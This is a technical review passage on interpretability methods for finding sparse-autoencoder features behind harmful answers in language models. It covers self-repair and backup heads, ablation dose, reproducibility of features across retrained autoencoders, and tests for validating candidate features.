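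| Try every subset | About 1 million | 121 days |

The first three tests take only 41 runs per prompt, so there is little reason to skip them. Testing all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 candidates would take almost 14 hours for a single prompt.

Testing random subsets is more efficient for large sets of components. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits a model made of many small decision trees to the outputs of random subsets, then extracts the strongest interactions from it. This works because an interaction among several components usually comes with interactions among smaller groups of them. In two test tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one component from a top interaction were also among the strongest interactions. At the highest setting tested, the method needs about 5,300 runs for 100 components, compared with about 20,000 for its predecessor.

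Modelling interactions may be unnecessary if the aim is only to find important components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for mathematics. An additive model fitted to 300 random subsets of all 1,024 heads found a set of five about as good as the set ProxySPEX found by searching only three layers with 500 runs. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of runs, which put it at a disadvantage. But because the additive model also used random subsets, it could detect a head whose importance is hidden by a backup in the intact model, which removing heads one at a time would miss. Backups can have a large effect. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing three heads together with their backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate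 effects.

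## Allowing for compensation by later layers

The backup heads in GPT-2 are an example of self-repair, in which later components change their outputs and offset part of an ablation's effect. The zero-out influence score measures the model's output after later layers have responded to the zeroed feature, so a feature that contributes heavily to the intact model's output can get a low score.

### Direct and total effect

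*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two measures of a component's importance. Its total effect is the change in the output from removing the component and letting all later components respond. Its direct effect is the change from removing it while holding every later component at its value from the original run. The zero-out influence score S_j is a total effect.

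The direct effect of a feature needs no ablated run. The residual stream is a sum, so the feature's contribution z_j d_j is still part of it at the last layer. For the logit difference between a harmful and a safe token, the direct effect is

D_j = z_j (d_j · w) / s

where w is the difference between the model's stored directions for the two tokens, and s is the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream in the intact run. Only the feature's activation at the token just before the answer counts, because features at earlier tokens can reach the answer only through attention.

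Suppose a feature in the heart-medicine example directly raises the "Yes" logit by 2.0 relative to the "No" logit. A later backup component also raises the "Yes" logit, and does so more strongly when the feature is missing. A later suppressor component lowers the logit of whichever answer is ahead.

| Contribution to "Yes" over "No" | Intact | Feature zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
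| Backup | 0.3 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Suppressor | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The feature's direct effect is 2.0, but its score is only 0.3. A feature with a direct effect of 0.5 and no compensation would rank above it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two effects:

self-repair = D_j − S_j = 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7

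This gap can hide compensation, because many features also support the output indirectly through later layers. Suppose a feature's direct effect is 1.0, zeroing it out also removes another 0.8 of indirect support, and backups restore 0.8. Then D_j and S_j are both 1.0, and self-repair appears to be zero.

A total effect of zero can also have opposite explanations, as McGrath and colleagues show with two tiny models. In both, the output is y = x + f, and x equals the input u unless someone sets it to zero. In the erasure model, f is always −x, so y is always 0. In the self-repair model, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is set to zero, so y is always u. If x were a harmful feature, it would score zero in both models, even though it is irrelevant to the output in the erasure model and normally produces the whole output in the self-repair model.

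### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top-ranked token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the total effect on the same logit.

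They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, since removing a layer should also damage whatever depends on it. But for most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the favoured token, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was removed.

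At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a direct effect of 2.0 would give a total effect of 0.6. The model repaired itself even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair.

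Direct effects can't simply replace the zero-out score, though. The earliest layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they work by supplying information to later ones. A ranking by direct effect would miss harmful features that work this way.

### Self-repair in single heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so compensation might have been a reaction to the size of the damage. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single attention heads, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tested models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, on up to a million tokens each. For many heads in later layers, the model compensated for the removal (self-repair) on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

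The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely. For the same head, later components restored little of the lost effect on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where removing the head improved the prediction. A fixed correction, such as multiplying every score by three, therefore could not recover the direct effects.

Part of the repair came from normalisation. If s is the normalisation factor in the intact run and s′ the factor after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

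change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × (original logit) − (s/s′) × (direct effect)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head directly contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes s/s′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the removed 0.5 contribution. The same formula applies to logit differences. If the harmful token leads the safe one by 2 logits and the feature directly contributes 0.5 of that lead, the same scale ratio changes the lead by 0.04 − 0.51 = −0.47. Using the logit difference as M therefore removes most of this distortion when the lead is small.

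Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication. In one head they examined closely, zeroing reduced the normalisation factor on all the tokens where the head mattered most, while resampling reduced it on 91% of them. They suggest either holding the normalisation factor fixed or avoiding zero-ablation. The distortion should be smaller for SAE features, but it is easy to check by holding the factor fixed.

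Other repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and counteract it less when it is removed. In Llama 7B, the most important of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons involved varied by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. A list of compensating neurons from one set of harmful prompts may therefore not apply to another.

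### Removing the primary components first

A backup has the opposite problem from the component it replaces. It contributes little while the primary component is present, so removing it alone has little effect. Gong and colleagues published a method for finding backups in July 2026, called conditional co-ablation. They remove a known set P of primary components, then compare each remaining component's effect with and without P:

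growth of u = E(effect of removing u when P is missing) − E(effect of removing u when P is present)

E measures the size of a change in the logits, weighted by how strongly the output probabilities respond to it. For small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence. A backup's effect grows when P is missing. A component that is always important has a large effect whether or not P is present, so subtracting one effect from the other removes it from the top of the list.

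Gong and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, again using the task of completing sentences with the right name. Earlier research had found that three primary heads supply the name and eight others serve as backups. In the intact model, the logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than the logit for the wrong one.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
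| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing a random set of the same size had a roughly additive effect, so the excess wasn't simply the result of removing many heads.

The score of 0.28 greatly understates the direct contribution of the three primary heads, which was 2.52 logits in the intact model. When those heads were missing, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The other 133 heads went from lowering the lead by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39, slightly more than the backups' combined change. Much of the compensation therefore came from heads outside the documented backup set.

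Ranking heads by growth separated the backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94. Ranking them by the effect of removing each one from the intact model gave 0.60, and ranking them by their effect after the primaries were removed, without subtracting the earlier effect, gave 0.76. The researchers also tried using 16 sets of three other heads as P, all at similar depths and causing similar damage when removed. The AUROC then averaged 0.40, so the method depends on starting from the right primary components.

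To check that the selected heads were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads again while holding the eight heads with the most growth at their outputs from the intact model. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented backup heads and 0.27 for random heads.

The evidence is weaker outside this task. In twelve tests with four kinds of primary heads, growth agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also can't find the primary set by itself, so someone studying harmful answers would have to supply it, for example from the features with the largest direct effects.

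### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu propose a simpler explanation for self-repair, arguing that it looks irregular partly because researchers don't control how much of a component's signal each ablation removes.

Their experiments used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. The model had to answer "True" or "False". Suppose a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. The average m = (a + a′)/2 is what the two have in common, and the difference Δ = a′ − a is the signal that distinguishes them. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives the dose

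λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the signal, and −1 replaces it with the partner's. If a = 5 and a′ = 1, zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 2 × 3/(−4) = −1.5, which moves the neuron past its partner's value. Mean ablation gives doses near 0 on average, but some pairs in the study received doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Experiments that appear to use the same ablation can therefore remove very different amounts of signal.

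Ahmad and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In each model, they found one or two neurons whose signal was especially important. Swapping it for the partner's cut the model's average preference for the right answer by 53–57%. They then varied the dose and measured how much later units contributed to the right answer. For doses between −1 and 1, the natural range, they describe the contribution of a unit r as a straight line:

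E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The constant own_r is what the unit contributes when the signal is missing, and γ_r is how strongly its contribution depends on the signal. As the signal weakens, a unit with a negative γ_r (a counterweight) contributes more to the right answer, and a unit with a positive γ_r (a relay) contributes less.

The researchers tested 81 units in later layers (neurons, parts of attention heads and directions derived from the weights). They used only the weights to choose units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". Slopes were reliably different from zero for 68 units, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 explained 65–91% of the variance at −½ and ½, depending on the model.

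This shows that the response is smooth and close to linear, but Ahmad and colleagues report that a curve with a quadratic term fitted the held-out doses clearly better than a straight line. The 68 units passed a test for having a slope, which is easier to pass than a test for linearity. At doses beyond −1, the response levelled off and the line no longer fitted.

On this account, compensation comes from opposition that already exists in the intact model. One neuron in Qwen lowered the lead of the right answer by 2.86 logits on true statements, but by only 0.50 after the swap. This weaker opposition restored 2.36 logits without any component taking over the lost function. In Gemma, one neuron went from lowering the lead by 1.42 logits to raising it by 0.47.

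Ahmad and colleagues also estimated that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. This is compatible with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because deleting a signal shrinks the residual stream, while swapping it may not.

### Switches and standing opposition

The alternative view is that backups are inactive until something fails. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant, and the self-repair model of McGrath and colleagues includes a switch that turns them on after a failure. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct whatever errors remain in the language model's current prediction, so that a later head does a job only if an earlier one hasn't done it.

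Removing a component completely can't distinguish these views. In the following example, all three later units add 1 logit when the signal disappears.

| Signal remaining | Switch | Dormant, but responds evenly | Standing opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Partial removal distinguishes the switch from the other two because the switch doesn't respond to small losses. Measuring the unit's contribution in the intact model then distinguishes the dormant unit from the standing opponent. A unit can contribute nothing in the intact model and still respond linearly to losses, so dormancy alone doesn't contradict the dose account. Gong and colleagues' formal example of a dormant backup responds in this way.

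In their GPT-2 experiments, they scaled down the output of the three primary heads in four equal steps and measured how much further the right name's lead fell when they also removed a backup head. The average additional drop rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits. These nearly equal increases fit the view that backup heads compensate more as the primary heads' output shrinks better than the view that they activate all at once.

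Ahmad and colleagues studied the same task and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their law, all of them counterweights. But the documented backups already supported the right name in the intact model, with a total direct contribution of 0.57 logits. For these heads, "opposition" can only mean that they contribute less when the signal from the primaries is stronger, not that they necessarily work against the answer.

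Neither experiment rules out switches, because both averaged over many prompts. If a backup switches on at 80% of the signal on one prompt and at 30% on another, its average response can still look like a straight line. A better test would reduce the signal in small steps on single prompts and look for flat sections followed by jumps. A second test would measure the gradient in the intact model, where a true switch has no slope. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component that barely depends on the signal in the intact model but responds clearly to ablation would contradict their account.

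### What carries over to SAE features

All these experiments removed layers, heads or neurons, and none zeroed an SAE feature. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues listed as an open question whether the Hydra effect also occurs for features, and the later studies don't answer it.

The same mechanism should apply to SAE features. Later layers receive only the activation that remains after the ablation, so they respond in the same way whether the removed vector came from a head, a neuron or an SAE feature. The definitions of direct effect, total effect and self-repair therefore apply to features unchanged.

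Later layers could compensate more or less for a zeroed feature than for an ablated head. A feature can combine information from several earlier components, so zeroing it may remove the contributions of both a primary head and its backup, if both come before the SAE's layer, which would reduce compensation. But the reconstruction error and related features stay in place, and attention can bring back the same information from other tokens, so later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed. Compensation should be small for features near the end of the model, because few layers follow them.

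The dose formula is more convenient for sparse features than for dense ones. If a sparse feature has activation 3 on a harmful prompt and 0 on its harmless partner, zeroing it gives a dose of exactly −1, the edge of the natural range. If a dense feature has activations of 12 and 8, zeroing it gives a dose of −5, where the response to neurons was no longer linear. A feature for medicine names that is equally active on both prompts does not distinguish them, so Δ is zero and the dose is undefined. Whether later units respond linearly to SAE features is untested, even within the natural range.

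Some of the methods could be transferred with little extra compute. Computing D_j alongside S_j requires no extra runs and shows which features have a large direct effect but a low score. Researchers can zero each of these features, record which later components change their direct contributions, and then repeat the ablation with those components held at their values from the intact run. If the score rises substantially, compensation was hiding the feature's effect.

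An SAE at a later layer could show which features grow after the ablation. Researchers could measure whether these features have become more important by calculating their gradient attribution before and after removing the first feature and taking the difference. Gong and colleagues tried this on attention heads, and the plain version, gradient times activation, found the documented backup heads with an AUROC of 0.91. Scoring every feature in the later SAE would take only two backward passes per prompt, but the estimates could fail on plateaus, as they do for single scores.

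The weights may also help predict which later units will respond. Ahmad and colleagues found that the strength of a unit's response, |γ_r|, had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how closely its input weights matched the important neurons' output direction. For an SAE feature, the decoder direction d_j would replace the neuron's output direction. This comparison doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it misses responses that depend on attention patterns.

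These experiments also measured single-token answers, mostly facts, names or "True" and "False". After an ablation, a model writing a longer answer may start with a harmless sentence and return to the harmful content later. Researchers can detect this by measuring the rate of harmful answers, but not from direct effects or scores for the first token. If zeroing a feature with a large direct effect doesn't lower that rate, removing the feature alone isn't a remedy, even if it helped produce the harmful answers in the intact model.

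## Checking whether the ranking survives a retrained autoencoder

A zero-out influence score describes a feature of one SAE, and that feature might not reappear if researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. The feature could still correspond to something real in the language model, but its score may partly reflect how one training run happened to divide up the activations.

### Why two runs give different dictionaries

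SAE training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the loss. The loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small step improves, and the random start affects which one training reaches. The features are also numbered arbitrarily, so feature 3993 in one SAE has no connection with feature 3993 in another.

Researchers therefore match features by the cosine of their decoder directions:

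cos(d_j, d′_k) = (d_j · d′_k) / (‖d_j‖ ‖d′_k‖)

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The simplest rule is to find the closest direction in the other SAE and count it as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,000 each for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of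 the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear and accurate descriptions, so a missing match doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless.

Retrained SAEs usually have a smaller share of their features in common when their dictionaries are larger. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches for 91.8% of features in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, though the largest SAEs also had more active features per token.

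At the low end, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) matched only 1.1% to 3.9% of features, counting two features as a match only if each was the other's closest. The main reason could be too little training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited compute, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between decoders is still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. The stricter matching rule is probably not the main reason, because one-to-one rules barely changed the counts in other studies.

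Even with more training, some features don't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The share of these unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion training tokens.

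Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. But each SAE learned different directions within that region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs reliably recovered the other 80, but a typical feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

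Removing unstable features usually had little effect on the model's predictions. Removing stable features did much more damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. But they chose both sets at random, and an average over random features is weak evidence about the few at the top of an importance ranking.

### Massive activations at the top of the ranking

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan reported in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the features with the largest ablation effects were often the least reproducible. The cause is massive activations, extreme values that many models produce at certain tokens, often the first in a text. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

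Researchers trained TopK sparse autoencoders on ten models, with up to five random starts for each. They ranked the features by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's next-token predictions, then looked for matches in the other runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

The table shows the percentage of features with a match for each of the eight models, ordered from the highest to the lowest share of variance on the dominant direction.

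| Model | Variance on the dominant direction | All features matched | Top 50 matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 49.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 58.1% | 87.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% |

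Results for Llama 3.1 70B were similar to those for the smaller Llama, with matches for 38% of the top 50 features and 56% of all features. In Pythia-70M, the two rates were almost equal.

The Gemma models are the exception, since their top features were more reproducible than the rest. The dominant direction also accounts for the least variance in these models, which fits the explanation. Pythia-1.4B also allows a test within a single model. In its final layer, the dominant direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features had a match.

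The failure is also concentrated near the top of the ranking. Among GPT-2's top 300 features, 60% had a match, a higher share than in the whole dictionary. Across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation in every model. This concentration reconciles the result with that of Gerasimov and colleagues, because a few dozen influential features would hardly affect the average for a large random sample of unstable ones.

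Delisle and Tan call these influential features tiles, because several of them together cover the dominant direction. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features. They measured each feature's alignment, the squared cosine between its decoder direction and the dominant one. Features with an alignment below 0.01 reappeared at the normal rate. Tiles had intermediate alignments, and at most 2.6% of them reappeared. Some SAEs also had one or two features with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these reappeared in every run.

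### How a broken cancellation inflates a score

Suppose an activation is (1.6, 0), where the first coordinate lies along the dominant direction. An SAE could rebuild it with one feature, or with two features whose directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). If both features have activation 1, their sum is (1.6, 0) because the second coordinates cancel. TopK training does little to favor one feature over two, as long as the SAE stays within its limit on active features.

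Zeroing the first feature leaves (0.8, −0.6), although the second coordinate was 0 in the original activation. The ablation has created an off-distribution activation, and the score includes the later layers' response to it. Keeping the reconstruction error in place doesn't prevent this, because the ablation still subtracts the same vector.

Suppose the output measure is M = 0.1x + 2y, where x and y are the two coordinates. The intact value is 0.16. Another measure, M = 0.1x − 2y², has the same intact value but falls whenever y moves away from zero, much as prediction quality falls when an activation is disturbed.

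| Feature removed | Activation left | Score with 0.1x + 2y | Score with 0.1x − 2y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | −1.12 | 0.80 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With the first measure, one feature seems to promote harm strongly and the other seems to prevent it. With the second, both seem important. Yet the two features together contribute only 0.16. The part that cancels grows as the two directions tilt further away from the dominant one, so the distortion has no upper limit.

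The example also shows why tiles fail to match. Another SAE could use a third coordinate to rebuild (1.6, 0, 0) from (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Each of these directions has a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each of the original two. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the SAEs share no feature even though both reconstruct the activation perfectly.

There is good evidence that this happens in real models. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 97.5% of the total effect, although the SAE still rebuilt the dominant direction exactly as before. The result was similar in Gemma, where the top features are reproducible, so this test alone doesn't prove cancellation. A more direct test adds up the squared sizes of the separate contributions outside the dominant direction and divides the total by the squared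 size of their sum. This ratio was slightly below 1 for random features. For features aligned with the dominant direction, it was 1.9 in Gemma 2 9B and 457 in Qwen, so the contributions in Qwen cancelled almost completely.

### Other scores and other tokens

Changing the ablation method doesn't reliably solve the problem. In GPT-2, only 4.0% of the top 50 features had a match when Delisle and Tan replaced activations with their mean, and 12.5% when they ranked by the absolute size of activation times gradient. The gradient ranking was unstable even in Gemma 2 9B, where matches for the top 50 fell from 92% with zero-ablation to 16%, so the Gemma exception doesn't extend to screening with gradients.

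Resampling helped in some models when the researchers resampled only where the feature was already active and drew only nonzero values. This raised the top-50 rate to 83% in GPT-2 but to just 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

All these rankings measured the prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text, not harm. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the loss used for ranking, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features with a match rose from 5.5% to 70%, without any retraining. A score computed only on the model's answer also leaves out that position, so it may be less affected. But in Qwen, the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance after the first position is removed, so the problem could persist there.

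### Three remedies

The most thorough remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE. Delisle and Tan subtracted each activation's component along that direction, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the component back after reconstruction. In the models where the top features had been less reproducible than the rest, this raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction by 0.8–33.9% in every model tested.

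A penalty on the total size of the activations also works, because it favours aligned features. In the example above, one aligned feature can rebuild a vector of length 1.6 with an activation of 1.6, while the two tilted features need a total of 2. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the top-50 rate from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty reached 95% to 100% in every model tested.

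The penalty still left tiles rather than one aligned feature. The number of GPT-2 features with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now had a match, up from 3%, so the penalty apparently makes different runs divide the signal in much the same way.

Researchers who can't retrain an SAE can exclude features with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking. This removed only 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 had a match. An alignment of 0.01 is a cosine of just 0.1, so the filter could also discard a genuine harmful feature that leans slightly toward the dominant direction. It would be sensible to test the excluded features separately.

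| Model | Top 50 matched, original | Dominant direction removed before training | Aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

Excluding aligned features also made the ranking more useful for changing behaviour in three of the four models. The researchers chose five features from the top 50 and copied their activations from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, to try to change the verb the model preferred. With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After the exclusion, it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, it worked in about 65% of cases with or without the exclusion.

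### Whether an ablation transfers

Two features with similar decoder directions can behave differently, because their encoders determine when they fire. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

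They therefore also define a causal similarity, which compares what happens to the output when each feature is set to zero. If e_j is the change in the output from zeroing feature j in one SAE and e′_k the change from zeroing feature k in the other, then

causal similarity = E[e_j · e′_k] / √(E‖e_j‖² · E‖e′_k‖²)

This similarity is a cosine, so it ignores the size of the effects. A matched ablation with exactly half the effect of the original on every input still has a similarity of 1.

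Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a measure that does count size. The experiments used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and trained five SAEs in each of three settings. For each sampled feature, Li zeroed it, separately zeroed its match in another SAE, and compared the resulting changes δ and δ′ in the model's output on the same images:

output error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

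The ablation counted as transferring if this error was at most 0.25. A matched ablation with half the effect in the same direction has an error of exactly 0.25.

| Setting | Pairs that transferred, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of those that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

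No pair transferred when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions. No pair with either cosine at or below 0.7 transferred in these settings, so a strong match was necessary. It was not sufficient, because 208 of the 512 strong matches in DINOv2's layer 6 failed to transfer. Replacing a poor match with a weighted combination of features from the second SAE rarely helped, so feature splitting doesn't explain most failures.

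A cheaper test compares what the two features add at the SAE's own layer. If the decoder directions have length 1, the error there is

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the overall size of the second feature's activations divided by that of the first. If the features fire identically, r and ρ are both 1, and the error is 2 − 2c. Keeping it at or below 0.25 then requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.875. A cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6, so the usual matching threshold is far too lenient for deciding whether two ablations do the same thing.

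On new images, predictions from the layer error were wrong for 27 to 42 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 56 to 81 for a rule based on the encoder and decoder cosines. In DINOv2's layer 6, computing the layer error added about 0.01 seconds per pair, and the full test added about 1.1 seconds. But one pair had a layer error of only 0.18 and an output error of 0.45 on another independent set of images, so an important feature still needs the full test.

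The formulas also apply to language models, with logits or another output measure in place of the image model's output. The percentages probably don't carry over, because Li used SAEs with a penalty on activation size, which should reduce tiling, and because image models don't generate answers word by word. The criterion is stricter than comparing zero-out influence scores, since two ablations can change M equally while changing the rest of the output in different ways.

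Delisle and Tan provide some related evidence from language models. They repeated their verb edits after replacing the five chosen features with their matches in another SAE. When they excluded aligned features from the ranking, success rates changed by less than half a percentage point. However, these edits copied activations between sentences instead of zeroing them, and verb agreement is much simpler than harmful behaviour.

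### Repeating the ranking on a second SAE

Researchers can check a ranking of harmful features as follows:

1. Train a second SAE on the same layer and data with the same settings but a different random start.
2. Repeat the whole search on it, including the selection of candidates, with the same prompts and output measure.
3. For each of the top N features in the first SAE, look for a match in the second SAE's whole dictionary and in its top N.
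4. Do the same for random features that fire about as often, as a baseline.
5. For every matched pair, calculate the layer error and compare the effects of the two ablations.

Public SAEs may not be independent enough for the first step. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same random seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Two of those SAEs could therefore agree more than two SAEs trained with different seeds would.

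Both rankings should also use the same tokens. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from one random start, varying one training choice at a time. A common practice is to measure a feature's effect at the token where it fires hardest, but any two of these SAEs chose the same token for only 13.9% of features. Noël measured how well a ranking would carry over to other SAEs with the coefficient

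reliability = v_a / (v_a + v_ab + v_e/n)

where v_a is the variance between features, v_ab is the variance from SAEs disagreeing about particular features, v_e is the remaining variance, and n is the number of SAEs. Measuring every SAE at the same tokens raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.87 for the same 93 features. Averages over only the tokens where a feature fires could have a similar problem, because two SAEs may fire on different tokens.

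The main figure to report is

overlap = (top-N features with a match in the other top N) / N

Suppose 14 of the top 20 features have a match somewhere in the second SAE, but only 9 have a match in its top 20. The top-20 overlap is then 9/20 = 45%. If 10 of 20 random features also have a match somewhere in the second SAE, the top features are only slightly more reproducible than average.

For the five features with a match outside the second top 20, the match may fire on different tokens, or other features in the second SAE may have absorbed part of their role. The six without any match could be tiles, and the researchers can test this by checking their alignment with the dominant direction. They could also be real concepts that the second run missed, or one run's way of dividing a region that both SAEs cover. Zeroing each SAE's top 20 as a group helps distinguish these cases. If the two groups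 have similar effects on the harmful answers, both SAEs have probably found the same signal, even though they split it into different features.

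## Testing a candidate before calling it harmful

A feature that ranks highly, even on a second SAE, is only a candidate. Its score may be a fluke of the prompts used in the search, or removing any equally active feature might do as much damage. Five tests can each rule out a different error.

| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Repeat the ablation on prompts that weren't used to select the feature | A high score due to chance or to the wording of the first prompts |
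| Remove random features that fire as often and as strongly | An effect that any ablation of that size would have |
| Steer with the feature in both directions | A feature that accompanies the behaviour but doesn't control it |
| Let the model write freely and have a judge grade the answers | A shift in one token's probability that leaves the answers just as harmful |
| Repeat the intervention on harmless prompts | A feature that carries a topic or a general ability |

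### New prompts

The highest of many noisy scores usually exaggerates its feature's effect. If 1,000 features have no effect and each score has a standard error of 0.1 logits, the top score will be about 0.32, but the same feature will score about zero on new prompts.

The new prompts should also differ in content and wording. Munigety's five-stage method, published in May 2026, has a separate stage for this. Researchers first write down what they are looking for and what would count as finding it. They then extract candidate features, test them by intervention, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and measure how well the features would work as monitors in a deployed system.

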